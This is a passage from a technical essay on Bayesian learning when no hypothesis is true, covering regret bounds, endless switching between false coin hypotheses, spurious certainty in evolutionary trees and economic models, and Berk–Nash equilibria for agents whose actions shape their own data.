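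The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the successive forecasts, so a forecaster's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the sequence. A Bayesian agent's probability for the sequence is the weighted average of the probabilities under its hypotheses, with the prior weights. This average is at least as large as any single term in it. If hypothesis h has prior weight w, then

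agent's probability of the data ≥ w × probability of the data under h

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

agent's total log loss ≤ total log loss of h + log(1/w)

With four equally weighted coin hypotheses, the agent's total log loss can exceed that of the best hypothesis by at most log 4, or 1.386. This limit holds however many tosses there are, even if an opponent who can predict the agent's forecasts chooses every outcome. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million, the limit is 13.8.

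MIRI describes hypotheses as rival forecasters, or experts, whose current weights are the agent's trust in them. By Bayes' rule, an expert's new weight is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the data and divided by the probability the agent gave to the data. The agent's log loss therefore exceeds the expert's by exactly the increase in the logarithm of the expert's weight. Since no weight can exceed 1, this excess is at most log(1/w), where w is the expert's prior weight. When the excess is close to that limit, the agent trusts the expert almost completely and makes almost the same forecasts.

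Shalizi points out that the updating rule has the same form as a standard equation for natural selection. Each hypothesis corresponds to a type in a population, its weight is that type's share of the population, and the probability it gives to new data is that type's fitness. Updating involves selection but no mutation, so it never produces a hypothesis that was absent at the start.

The original agent, with only 0.25 and 0.75 in its class, shows how little the guarantee can be worth. Suppose that 52 of 100 tosses land heads:

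| Forecaster | Total log loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 on every toss | 85.9 |
| 0.75 on every toss | 81.5 |
| Bayesian agent with both hypotheses | 82.2 |
| 0.5 on every toss | 69.3 |

As guaranteed, the agent's total loss ends up within 0.7 of its better expert's. But on a fair coin, a forecaster who always says 0.5 beats either expert by an average of 0.144 per toss. The guarantee covers only experts in the agent's class, so it doesn't limit how far the agent falls behind this forecaster as the tosses continue.

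The agent could have matched that forecaster by keeping half its weight on each expert. This works because, as Shalizi points out, the divergence of an averaged forecast equals the average divergence of the experts minus a term that measures their disagreement. With equal weights on 0.25 and 0.75, both terms are 0.144, so the averaged forecast has zero divergence. Updating loses most of this benefit because it moves the weight to one expert.

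### The cost of competing with the best hypothesis

In its simple form, the bound is useless for a class that contains every coin from 0.25 to 0.75, because an evenly spread prior gives each coin zero weight. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, study how well a forecaster can do in such cases. They measure this by regret, here the forecaster's expected log loss minus that of the best-fitting hypothesis in the class. They let the true process be anything in a wider set and look for the forecaster with the smallest worst-case regret.

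Allowing for true processes outside the hypothesis class usually makes the forecaster's task barely harder. The worst-case regret depends on how much can be learned about the true process from the data, minus the divergence between that process and the class. If the true process is far from the class, the forecaster has more to learn, but the hypothesis it is compared with also forecasts badly. The hard cases are therefore true processes inside the class or just outside it. Feder and Polyanskiy showed this in 2021 for forecasts of a whole sequence, and Vituri and Feder extended it to forecasting the next outcome from a batch of earlier ones.

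In their calculations for coins, the class contains the heads probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75, and the sample size is 1,000. The worst-case regret on the next toss is 0.000490 if the true coin is also in that range, and rises only to 0.000491 if the true coin can have any heads probability from 0 to 1.

The best forecaster in that calculation may give weight to processes outside the class, which a Bayesian with a fixed class cannot do. Vituri and Feder also consider a forecaster that can only average over its own hypotheses. With the same range of coins, its total regret is about 0.3 bits (0.2 nats) higher than if the true coin were sure to lie in the range. This extra regret does not grow with the number of tosses. For a thousand tosses, their formulas give a total regret of about 2.3, or 0.0023 per toss. They prove that the extra regret also stays fixed for a broad family of smooth classes,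 under regularity conditions, and that the best prior is the one that would be best if the class were correct.

Regret can be negative. For example, if the hypotheses are coins of every possible bias and the true process nearly always repeats the previous toss, the best-fitting coin, by symmetry, has a 0.5 chance of heads. But the data may well begin with 100 heads, on which a forecaster who always says 0.5 loses 69.3 nats. A Bayesian with an even prior over all the coins loses only 4.6, because it soon learns to expect heads. So the hypothesis that fits best on average can forecast the actual sequence poorly, and an agent that keeps learning can do better.

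The reassuring results fail in some infinite-dimensional problems. In an example from Feder and Polyanskiy, each observation is an infinite list of noisy numbers. The class allows only the first number to have a nonzero average, but the true process may also give each later number a tiny nonzero average. Many different true processes are then extremely close to the class, and worst-case regret grows like the square of log n, instead of like log n as it would if the class were correct.

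An agent can also have low regret and still forecast badly. An agent whose only hypothesis is the 0.9 coin has zero regret on every sequence, since it always matches the best hypothesis it has.

### What can go wrong besides forecasting loss

Besides endless oscillation, Demski and Garrabrant list four failures for agents without a true hypothesis. Bounded log loss does not rule them out, and small examples of each are easy to construct.

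A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 60% probability happen about 60% of the time. The agent with four coins is not calibrated, because it ends up giving heads a 60% probability on every toss, and heads come up half the time. More tosses only make it more confident in the 60% figure.

The best-fitting hypothesis can be wrong about an average by any amount. Suppose a fund gains $100 on nine days in ten and loses $1,900 on the tenth, so that on average it loses $100 a day. An investor's hypotheses all have daily results scattered symmetrically around some central value, with the probability halving for each further $100 of distance. Log loss then rises in proportion to the distance from the centre, so the best-fitting centre is the median, which is a gain of $100. The investor ends up confident that the fund makes $100 a day on average. If the loss on the bad days were ten times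 as large, the true average would be much lower but the investor's estimate would be the same.

Hidden variables are quantities that an agent infers but never observes. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's models, a worker's output is ability plus effort, multiplied by an unknown rate of return, with random noise. Suppose the worker's ability is 1, the worker is convinced it is 2, and effort is always 2. If the true rate is 4, output averages (1 + 2) × 4 = 12. The overconfident worker explains the same 12 as (2 + 2) × 3 and concludes that the rate is 3. The worker's forecasts of output are exactly right, but the worker underestimates how much more effort would raise output.

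An agent can learn the wrong causal structure in a similar way. Suppose it watches a red lamp and a green lamp that a hidden switch turns on and off together. It considers only two hypotheses, that the lamps are independent and that the red one triggers the green one. The trigger hypothesis predicts everything the agent sees, so it gains all the weight. If someone then unscrews the red bulb, the agent expects the green lamp to go dark, but it stays lit.

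The worker and the lamp-watcher both forecast their data perfectly, with a KL divergence of zero. They are wrong about things they never get to check against the data, so a low log loss does not rule out such mistakes.

### Best fit, nearness and good decisions

The best-fitting hypothesis can be farther from the true probability than another available hypothesis. Suppose a coin's true probability of heads is 0.1, and the agent's hypotheses are 0.01 and 0.2. The 0.01 hypothesis is nearer, but 0.2 fits better, with a KL divergence of 0.037 against 0.144. Log loss heavily penalizes giving a very small probability to something that happens, and heads happen ten times as often as the 0.01 hypothesis implies. For a fair coin, the nearest hypothesis does fit best, because the KL divergence depends only on a hypothesis's distance from 0.5 and increases with it.

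Leaving out a single possibility can produce a more extreme case. Suppose a fair coin lands on its edge once in a million tosses. One of the agent's hypotheses says that heads and tails are equally likely but gives the edge a probability of zero. The other gives heads a probability of about 0.75 and allows for the edge. The agent will trust the fair-coin hypothesis almost completely until the coin first lands on its edge, when that hypothesis's weight drops to zero. From then on, the agent expects about three heads in every four tosses. The second hypothesis does have the lower KL divergence, since the divergence of the fair-coin hypothesis is infinite, but hardly anyone who had to bet on heads or tails would prefer it.

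Whether a hypothesis is good for decisions depends on the stakes, which log loss does not measure. Suppose someone offers the agent with four coins a ticket that costs 55 cents and pays a dollar on heads. On a fair coin, the ticket is worth 50 cents. Under the best-fitting hypothesis, 0.6, it is worth 60 cents, so the agent buys it and loses an average of 5 cents each time. An agent that believed the 0.3 hypothesis would value the ticket at 30 cents and rightly refuse it, although that hypothesis has more than four times the KL divergence.

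## Endless switching between two false hypotheses

An agent's actions can make its beliefs cycle, as they do for Nyarko's monopolist, but an agent that only watches a coin can also keep changing its mind forever. When two hypotheses tie for the best fit, Berk's theorem implies that nearly all the weight ends up on the pair, but it doesn't determine each one's share, so the shares can keep changing. If the coin is fair and the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.25 and 0.75, the shares never settle.

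### Berk's coin as a random walk

Each head adds log 3, or 1.099, to the log odds of 0.75 against 0.25, and each tail subtracts the same amount. A fair coin makes the two steps equally likely, so the log odds follow a random walk with no drift, which eventually reaches every level. From even odds, the chance of reaching a surplus of 10 heads before a surplus of *a* tails is *a* ÷ (*a* + 10). That is 50% when *a* is 10 and 99% when it is 990, and it approaches 1 as *a* grows. A surplus of 10 heads is therefore certain to come, and a surplus of 10 tails is certain to follow. The same is true of surpluses of a thousand. Esponda and Pouzo state that, with probability one, the weight on 0.25 comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 again and again.

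More data make moderate beliefs rarer. The chance that neither hypothesis has 99% of the weight is 38% after 100 tosses, 13% after 1,000, 4% after 10,000 and 0.4% after a million. After 10,000 tosses, one of the two false hypotheses holds more than 99.8% of the weight in 96% of runs, and the odds in favor of the leading one exceed roughly 10³² to 1 in half of all runs.

When the two false hypotheses are closer to the truth, the posterior only takes longer to strongly favour one of them. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, considered a fair coin and two hypotheses, that its probability of heads was 0.4 or that it was 0.6. The chance that neither hypothesis had a posterior probability of at least 99% was 27% after 1,000 tosses, 9% after 10,000 and 0.9% after a million.

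The prior makes no difference in the long run. An agent that starts with odds of a million to one in favor of 0.25 needs a surplus of 13 heads to cancel its prior, and it has about a 90% chance of seeing that surplus at some point in the first 10,000 tosses. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a 2026 review, makes the general point that a false model is more troublesome than a bad prior, because the prior's influence fades as the sample grows.

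Over a long run, the two hypotheses are unlikely to lead for about half the time each, and an even split is the least likely outcome. By the arcsine law, there is a 41% chance that one of them leads for at least 90% of the time, and only a 13% chance that each leads for between 40% and 60% of it. There is also a 50% chance that the lead does not change in the second half of the run. These probabilities are as accurate for a million tosses as for a thousand. An observer who watches one hypothesis lead from toss 5,000 to toss 10,000 could easily conclude that the lead will never change again.

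### Oscillation, cycles and indecision

The switching has no period. Another tie is certain, but the average wait for it is infinite, so there is no typical interval between ties. The first 10,000 tosses contain about 79 ties on average, and the first million only about 800.

The agent's weights cycle periodically only if the data themselves follow a pattern. On the alternating sequence from Putnam's construction, for example, the weight on the 0.75 hypothesis moves between 75% and 50% forever, so the agent never becomes confident in either hypothesis.

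Lasting indecision is a different outcome, and Yang and Zhu show when to expect it. They asked how the weights would be distributed if many researchers each drew a very large sample from the same source, and found three patterns. In one, every researcher ends up with the same moderate weight. This happens if the rival models overlap where they fit best. For example, if one model allows any heads probability from 0.4 to 0.6, another allows any from 0 to 1, and the coin is fair, the first model's weight approaches 5/6.

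Another pattern appears when the two models are distinct but their predictions can be arbitrarily close. Suppose a balance is accurate, but under one model it errs to the left by some unknown amount, and under the other it errs to the right. Both models allow errors arbitrarily close to zero. If they assume the correct amount of random measurement noise, the weight on "left" in a large sample is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If they assume too little noise, weights near 0 and 1 become more common than weights in the middle.

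Berk's coin belongs to the remaining pattern, which Yang and Zhu call "ugly". The hypotheses fit equally badly but make different predictions, and nearly every researcher becomes almost certain of one of them. If a hundred laboratories tossed the same fair coin 10,000 times each, about 48 would be almost sure of 0.25, about 48 would be almost sure of 0.75, and about four would still have some doubt. If they all kept tossing, each would eventually switch to the other value.

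### How close a tie has to be

Exact ties between hypotheses are rare, so Berk's coin may be only a curiosity. Some ties, including this one, come from symmetry, but a small change to either hypothesis breaks the tie. If 0.75 is replaced with 0.74, the new hypothesis has a KL divergence of 0.131, against 0.144 for 0.25. The posterior then settles on 0.74 after a finite number of switches.

The favoured hypothesis wins slowly. The log odds drift towards it by an average of 0.013 per toss, but each toss moves them by about 1.07 in one direction or the other. Over n tosses, the total drift grows in proportion to n and the noise in proportion to the square root of n, so the two are equal after about (1.07/0.013)², or roughly 7,000, tosses.

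| Tosses | Chance that 0.25 is ahead of 0.74 | Chance that 0.25 has over 99% of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 46% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 11% |
| 100,000 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis is ahead about a third of the time, and it then usually has nearly all the weight. An agent with this much data behaves much like one whose hypotheses tie exactly. So the objection is correct about infinite samples but offers little reassurance about finite ones.

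Yang and Zhu's own near tie is between 0.42 and 0.6, again with a fair coin. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis, 0.6, has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of samples. This happens more than 1% of the time at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable. Free parameters do not prevent this. In one example, two models misstate the size of random errors and each also has to estimate an average. The worse model had more than 99% of the weight in 5% of samples of 100.

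They also note that the problem disappears if both hypotheses err in the same direction, as 0.4 and 0.42 do. The drift explains only part of this. Since 0.4 and 0.6 fit a fair coin equally badly, the odds drift toward 0.42 at the same rate against either. The size of the random swings also matters, and it depends on how sharply the two hypotheses disagree, whatever their distance from the truth. Because 0.4 and 0.42 give nearly the same probability to each toss, a single toss barely moves the odds between them. The drift toward 0.42 matches the noise after about 31 tosses against 0.4, compared with about 2,400 against 0.6.

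### Runs that keep doubling

The examples so far use independent tosses, and one reply is that a richer class would calm the agent down. Laplace's rule of succession is the usual choice for coins. It comes from a prior spread evenly over all heads probabilities, and its forecast is

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

This forecast converges to the true probability on independent tosses of any coin. But suppose the sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

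| Latest run | Tosses so far | Laplace's forecast of heads | Odds for 0.75 against 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 heads | 7 | 0.667 | 27 to 1 |
| 8 tails | 15 | 0.353 | 1 to 243 |
| 16 heads | 31 | 0.667 | 177,147 to 1 |
| 32 tails | 63 | 0.338 | 1 to 10 billion |
| 64 heads | 127 | 0.667 | 3 × 10²⁰ to 1 |

Each run is slightly longer than everything before it, so it always changes whether heads or tails is in the majority. Laplace's forecast is exactly two thirds at the end of every run of heads and approaches one third at the end of the runs of tails. The agent's range of plausible coins keeps narrowing, so it grows more confident each time it switches between believing the coin's bias is near two thirds and believing it is near one third. The sequence is not random and its frequency of heads has no limit, so KL divergence, which needs a fixed probability of heads, cannot identify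 a best-fitting coin.

Demski's *Radical Probabilism*, an essay on the ideas of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, uses a similar sequence with runs of 5, 25, 125 and so on, which makes the forecast swing between about one sixth and five sixths. A defender of Bayes' rule can answer that a prior should include hypotheses in which tosses depend on one another. That would help with the earlier sequence, where a forecaster who always gives 90% to a repeat of the last toss has a total log loss of about 43 after 255 tosses, against 165 for Laplace's rule. The critic can then look for a sequence that defeats the larger class of hypotheses. Demski leaves open whether the critic or the defender would eventually succeed, and whether any general prior could guarantee convergence.

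The doubling runs also show that forecasts that swing can do better than a constant one. Laplace's rule has a log loss of 165 over the same 255 tosses, compared with 177 for a constant forecast of 0.5. It loses this advantage partway through each run, when heads and tails are level, and regains it by the end.

### Certain of settling down

An agent that uses Bayes' rule cannot foresee its own oscillation, because it always expects its next weight on a hypothesis to equal its present one, on average. Suppose the agent with the 0.25 and 0.75 coins has just seen a head, and so has 75% of its weight on 0.75. It then forecasts another head with probability 0.625. A head would raise the weight to 90%, and a tail would return it to 50%. Weighted by the agent's forecast, the average of these is 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 50% = 75%, the same as its present weight.

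Doob's theorem implies that a quantity with this property converges with probability one if it also stays between fixed bounds, as a weight must. Large swings are improbable under the agent's own beliefs. If the weight on 0.75 is now 10%, the agent gives a probability of at most 1/9 to its ever reaching 90%, because a higher chance would push the average future weight above 10%. The same limit applies to a switch back. Ten such switches therefore have a probability of at most about one in 3.5 billion, and an endless series has a probability of zero.

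With a fair coin, a weight of 75% falls to 70% on average after the next toss, because heads come up only half the time. The weight moves back toward the middle more often than the agent expects. Every switch that the agent considers unlikely is then certain to happen eventually, and the chance of at least ten in the first 10,000 tosses is about 70%.

Endless switching does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the data follow the agent's own probabilities. Esponda and Pouzo point out that even when the truth is in the class, the theorem covers only a set of hypotheses with a total prior weight of one. The true hypothesis might fall outside that set if the prior gives it zero weight, as a prior spread evenly over a continuous range does to every single value.

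### Whether beliefs ought to converge

*Radical Probabilism* argues that swinging endlessly between hypotheses is irrational, whatever the agent believes about its own future. Jeffrey held that a rational agent may change its probabilities without following Bayes' rule, as long as nobody can exploit it through bets. According to the essay, such an agent may make almost any single change but may not keep changing its mind forever.

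Suppose the agent's weight on 0.75 keeps rising above 50% and falling back below it. When the weight is 10%, a bookmaker offers the agent 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin is the 0.75 coin. The agent sells, since it values the ticket at 10 cents. When the weight reaches 90%, the agent expects to owe 90 cents, so it willingly returns the 50 cents and pays a one-cent fee to cancel the bet, before anyone has to find out which coin it is. The bookmaker waits for the weight to fall and repeats the process. The agent loses a cent each time, so its total loss grows without limit.

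An obvious reply draws on the essay's own reasoning. Demski rejects the standard betting argument for Bayes' rule because it assumes a bookmaker who knows how the agent will update. Nobody should be surprised to lose money to someone who knows more. But a bookmaker who is sure that the agent's weight will always swing back also knows something the agent doesn't. The agent believes there is an 8 in 9 chance that the weight never reaches 90%, in which case the coin is the 0.25 coin and the agent keeps the 50 cents, so it considers each sale an excellent deal.

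Demski's answer depends on a different standard for what a bookmaker may do. The essay notes that the argument in this form belongs to logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them. There, a bookmaker does not need a guaranteed profit, only a strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently and that makes unlimited money in the end. The bookmaker here needs no inside knowledge to try such a strategy. It never has more than one ticket at risk, so it can lose about 50 cents if the weight stops swinging, and otherwise it keeps making money forever.

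The disagreement is therefore about which losses count against an agent. If only the losses it could foresee given its beliefs count, an agent following Bayes' rule cannot be faulted, because it gives zero probability to endless switching. If losses in the actual world count, the fair coin is a counterexample. In a dialogue in the essay, a defender of Bayes' rule takes the first view and is content for his method to behave badly in a world he is certain he is not in. Jeffrey's character asks whether he is also content for it to perform badly in the real world, which is too big to be among his hypotheses.

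Yang and Zhu describe a similar choice for scientists. They see merit in regarding the polarised result as user error, since the researcher left out the true model, but add that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in a method of inference. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, a paper in philosophy of science, presents the same coin as an example of an unattractive feature of Bayesian inference, its tendency to confirm a false model as the data accumulate.

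Convergence alone would not help the agent much. An agent that believed in the 0.75 coin forever would have stable beliefs, and no bookmaker could exploit it in this way, but its total log loss after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin would be about 8,370. The switching agent's loss would be about 43 lower on average, because it follows whichever coin has done better so far. A forecaster who always said 0.5 would lose only 6,931. The essay's second argument is about this gap. Bayes' rule counts each new toss as much as the last, however many times the odds have already collapsed, so the two weights never settle near one half, where they would close the gap. Other updating rules can make the weights settle there, but they learn more slowly when one of the hypotheses is true.

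### Near-certainty about evolutionary trees

Biologists met this problem when comparing DNA to infer how species are related. A common method gives each possible family tree a posterior probability. An early Bayesian analysis, of 739 DNA sites from five species of great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999. The tree was biologically reasonable, but Yang and Zhu call the figure uncomfortably high. By 2018, so many probabilities came out at 100% that researchers usually reported only the lower ones. Different assumptions about how DNA changes sometimes produced conflicting trees from the same data, each with very high probability.

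To assign probabilities to DNA, a tree needs branch lengths, which represent the amount of change along each line of descent, and a model of how DNA changes. Averaging over a prior on the branch lengths turns each tree into a single hypothesis in the sense used for the coin. Since every model of DNA change is a simplification, all the trees yield false hypotheses, even the one with the correct relationships.

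Yang and Zhu tested this with simulated DNA, where they knew the true tree. In one set of simulations, four species split from a common ancestor at the same moment, which biologists call a star tree. The analysis considered only the three trees in which the species split in pairs. It also assumed that every DNA site changes at the same rate, while the simulated sites changed at different rates. The three trees were equally wrong and made different predictions, like the two coins. Yang and Zhu simulated a thousand datasets of each size. Although the data contained no information in favour of any of the three trees, one tree had more than 99% of the weight in 8% of the shortest datasets and in 97% of the longest.

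In the other set, one of the three trees was true, but only a very short branch distinguished it from the other two. The analysis made the same false assumption about rates, and the true tree fitted only slightly better than the others.

| DNA sites | Datasets giving a wrong tree over 99% | Datasets giving the true tree under 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% | 25.0% |
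| 100,000 | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

The results were considerably worse with 10,000 sites than with 1,000. A biologist who sequenced ten times as much DNA to resolve doubts would have been more likely to end up certain of a wrong tree.

The simulations show that this mechanism can produce spurious certainty, and Yang and Zhu suggest that it may be a major cause of such certainty in published trees. They also consider a rival explanation, that neighbouring sites influence one another and so carry less information than the analysis assumes. This should produce more spurious certainty in genes than in the DNA between them, where sites vary more independently. They report that the evidence suggests the opposite, although this does not establish how much their own mechanism contributes.

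### Economic models and brain scans

In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) looked for the same behaviour in published research. They began with the Smets–Wouters model, a standard model of a whole economy on which many central bank models are based. Smets and Wouters had compared a base version with eight variants, each of which fixed certain parameters. One variant received 99% of the posterior probability, but they continued with the base version, which received 1%. To see how the result might have differed with another sample, Oelrich and colleagues built a thousand artificial datasets from randomly drawn blocks of the original time series. In 35% of these, one version received more than 99% of the posterior probability, but the winner varied among five versions.

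The second example used brain scans of 25 people listening to speech to infer which of three brain regions receives the sound first. The published analysis gave one region a probability of 1.00. Oelrich and colleagues redrew the group of subjects at random 10,000 times. Most of the new groups gave very strong support to the same region, but some gave equally strong support to another, and few gave results in between.

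A resampled dataset repeats some observations and omits others, so its results may vary differently from those of fresh samples. Still, if one of the models were true and the prior weights were sensible, a posterior of 99% should be wrong only about once in a hundred times, and modest changes in the data should rarely produce the same confidence in several incompatible answers.

To find the causes, Oelrich and colleagues turned to linear regression, where they could calculate the spread exactly. They studied the Bayes factor, which is the number by which the data multiply the odds between two models. If both models assume the same known amount of noise, then across repeated samples

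variance of the log Bayes factor = r × d + r² × c ÷ 2

Here d measures how far apart the two models' best approximations to the truth are, relative to the assumed noise. The quantity c is the number of ways in which one model can adjust to the data and the other cannot, reduced to account for the prior. The ratio r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed one, so it exceeds 1 when the assumed variance is too small.

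The formula does not include either model's distance from the truth. Likewise, 0.42 had the same drift against 0.4 as against 0.6, but far more noise against 0.6. Distance from the truth matters only indirectly, because models that are far from the truth can also be far from each other. A researcher who compares a handful of very different theories is therefore at greater risk than one who compares many similar ones. The economic models look similar because they differ in only a few parameters, but they forecast seven quantities at once. Oelrich and colleagues show that in this case the variance can be large if the models differ on combinations of those quantities whose variation they underestimate.

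*Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026) makes this kind of variation part of the comparison. It calculates the range of Bayes factors to expect under each model and checks whether the observed one falls within it, which leaves a grey area where the right conclusion is to choose neither. Without this check, odds of 81 to 1 for 0.75 after 52 heads in 100 tosses of the coin would look like good evidence. If that hypothesis were true, heads would outnumber tails by about 50, give or take 9, but the observed surplus is 4.

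Recent work on evolutionary trees is mixed on how much of the overconfidence comes from near ties. *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data*, from 2025, compared five ways of measuring support for groups of related organisms in simulated data. All five overstated the support, and MrBayes, a widely used Bayesian program, was the second most overconfident. At least part of its overconfidence came from a consistent bias towards trees that needed fewer mutations than the true one, which remained even with the program's most general settings.

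Serra Silva and Telford (2026), in *Are interphylum spiralian relationships resolvable?*, examined a dispute over how five large groups of animals, including molluscs, flatworms and segmented worms, are related. There are 15 possible trees if one ignores where the root lies, and each has had support in at least one publication. Including the root's position gives 105. They scored all 105 on two datasets by the probability of the DNA-derived sequences given each tree, without calculating posteriors. Under a simple model that treats every site in the sequences alike, the scores differed significantly, and in one dataset the top 15 trees were exactly the 15 that placed flatworms on the first branch. Under a model that lets sites differ, no tree scored significantly better than the others on either dataset.

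The branches separating the groups were extremely short, as they would be if the groups arose in quick succession, so this looks like a near tie. Serra Silva and Telford attribute part of the preference for flatworms to a separate cause, a known artefact in which a lineage that has changed a great deal appears to branch off earlier than it did. This artefact makes the log odds drift toward the wrong answer, and if the drift is strong enough, longer sequences will increase the support for that answer.

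## When the agent's own actions produce its evidence

Many learners influence their own evidence, unlike an agent that only watches a coin. For example, a patient who takes a drug every day never observes a day without it. The learner's beliefs affect its actions, its actions affect the data, and the data affect its next beliefs.

Suppose the agent with the 0.25 and 0.75 coins has to call each toss, and a skilled thrower hears the call before throwing. Each of the agent's hypotheses gives heads a fixed probability, so neither allows the call to affect the toss. The agent uses Thompson sampling. Before each toss, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, then calls heads if it draws 0.75 and tails if it draws 0.25. Its beliefs then depend on how the thrower responds to the calls.

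| Thrower | Heads after a call of heads | Heads after a call of tails | Beliefs in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always prefers heads | 60% | 60% | settle on 0.75 |
| Obliges the agent | 60% | 40% | settle on 0.75 or 0.25, depending on luck |
| Thwarts the agent | 40% | 60% | never settle |

With the obliging thrower, an agent that leans toward the 0.75 hypothesis mostly calls heads, so it mostly sees heads and leans further. If the agent starts at even odds, each hypothesis has a 50% chance of winning. If the first three tosses land heads, the chance that 0.75 wins rises to 83%. Whichever hypothesis wins, the agent keeps producing data that favour it, an effect called lock-in.

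With the thwarting thrower, when the agent grows confident in either hypothesis, its calls produce evidence against that hypothesis, so the log odds drift back toward zero. Near-certainty therefore doesn't become more common over time, whereas with a fair coin it does. One hypothesis or the other has at least 99% of the weight about 19% of the time, however long the game lasts.

For the obliging and thwarting throwers, the best-fitting hypothesis depends on what the agent does. If the agent always calls heads to the obliging thrower, the KL divergence is 0.054 for the 0.75 hypothesis and 0.274 for the 0.25 hypothesis. If it always calls tails, the two figures swap. If it calls each equally often, both hypotheses average 0.164.

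### Berk–Nash equilibrium

An agent can settle only where its behaviour and its beliefs support each other. Esponda and Pouzo call such a state a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It consists of a frequency for each action, together with a belief, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Every action that the agent uses has the highest expected payoff under the belief.
- The belief gives weight only to hypotheses with the smallest average KL divergence, where each action counts in proportion to its frequency.

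The second condition applies Berk's theorem to data that the agent produces. With the obliging thrower, always calling heads is an equilibrium supported by the belief that the probability of heads is 0.75, and always calling tails is another, supported by the belief that it is 0.25.

An older concept, self-confirming equilibrium, requires an agent's beliefs to be correct about what it observes but allows them to be wrong about actions it never tries. An agent can be stuck with such wrong beliefs even if the truth is in its model class. A Berk–Nash equilibrium also allows errors about what the agent regularly observes. For example, the agent that always calls heads expects 75% heads but keeps getting 60%.

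Esponda and Pouzo prove that, with probability one, if the agent's actions converge to a single action, that action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Nearly all the agent's data eventually come from that action, so the agent's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit those data. If the action were clearly worse than another under all such beliefs, the agent would abandon it, so it could not have been the limit. The proof needs continuity and boundedness conditions like those behind Berk's theorem.

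So actions cannot converge where no single action is an equilibrium. Even when an equilibrium exists, the agent may never reach it. For agents with finitely many actions and outcomes, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack showed in 2021 which equilibria attract an agent that starts nearby. Esponda and Pouzo report that the action must be the only best one under every belief over the hypotheses that best fit the data it produces. The agent then converges to that action with high probability from any belief close enough to those hypotheses.

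### A monopolist who keeps changing the price

Nyarko's example of a monopolist has no equilibrium in which the firm always charges the same price. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the firm can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so it earns 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The firm doesn't know these averages, but it believes that mean sales follow a straight line, intercept − slope × price, with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true averages has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, so the firm has ruled it out.

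| Prices charged | Best-fitting line | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 2 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | any line through sales of 2 at price 10 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |
| 10 in one period out of 36 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A firm that has only charged a price of 2 underestimates how sharply demand falls, so it expects to sell 10 units at the high price of 10. It raises the price and sells about 2 units. If it then charged 10 for long enough, it would fit a demand line that predicted revenue of at least 53.6 at a price of 2, and would cut the price again, so it cannot settle on either price.

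In the only equilibrium, the firm charges the high price in one period out of 36, and the best-fitting line makes the two prices look equally good. If the firm charges 10 less often than this, the best-fitting line makes 10 look better, and if it charges 10 more often, 2 looks better. Esponda and Pouzo use this to prove that the share of periods with the high price converges to 1/36 for a firm that maximises its expected revenue in each period. The firm keeps switching prices without ever randomising, even though its beliefs settle on the line with a slope of 3.33, because at that belief the smallest fluctuation changes which price looks better.

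The firm loses little revenue by switching prices. It averages 66.7 a period, compared with 68 if it always charged the low price. Nyarko showed that the price would have converged to the best one if the firm's hypotheses had included the true demand line.

### Two hypotheses that recommend different actions

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, show that the three throwers cover all the cases, apart from ties, for an agent with two hypotheses, two actions and Thompson sampling. The hypotheses must recommend different actions. (If they recommend the same one, the agent always takes it, and Berk's theorem applies as it would to an observer.) The outcome depends on the drift of the log odds under each action:

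- If both actions produce data that favour the same hypothesis, the beliefs settle on it.
- If each hypothesis gains from the action it recommends, the beliefs settle on one of the two, and chance decides which.
- If each hypothesis loses from the action it recommends, the beliefs oscillate forever. The long-run share of time that they spend in any range approaches a fixed value, whatever the prior.

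A firm that is wrong about how strongly customers react to prices can land in any of these cases. Suppose average sales are intercept − slope × price, with random noise of variance 1. The firm is certain of a false slope and considers two intercepts, 12 and 8. In each period it draws one of them according to its weights and charges the price that would maximise revenue if that intercept were right, which is the intercept divided by twice the believed slope. From Dai and colleagues' formula for this problem,

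drift toward the higher intercept = gap between the intercepts × (true average sales − midpoint of the two predictions)

In the first case below, the firm believes the slope is 1 when it is 2, and the true intercept is 15. In the second, it believes the slope is 2 when it is 1, and the true intercept is 7.5.

| Case | Price | Sales predicted with 12 | Sales predicted with 8 | True average sales | Drift toward 12 |
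| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believed slope 1, true slope 2 | 6 (best if 12) | 6 | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| | 4 (best if 8) | 8 | 4 | 7 | +4 |
| Believed slope 2, true slope 1 | 3 (best if 12) | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | +2 |
| | 2 (best if 8) | 8 | 4 | 5.5 | −2 |

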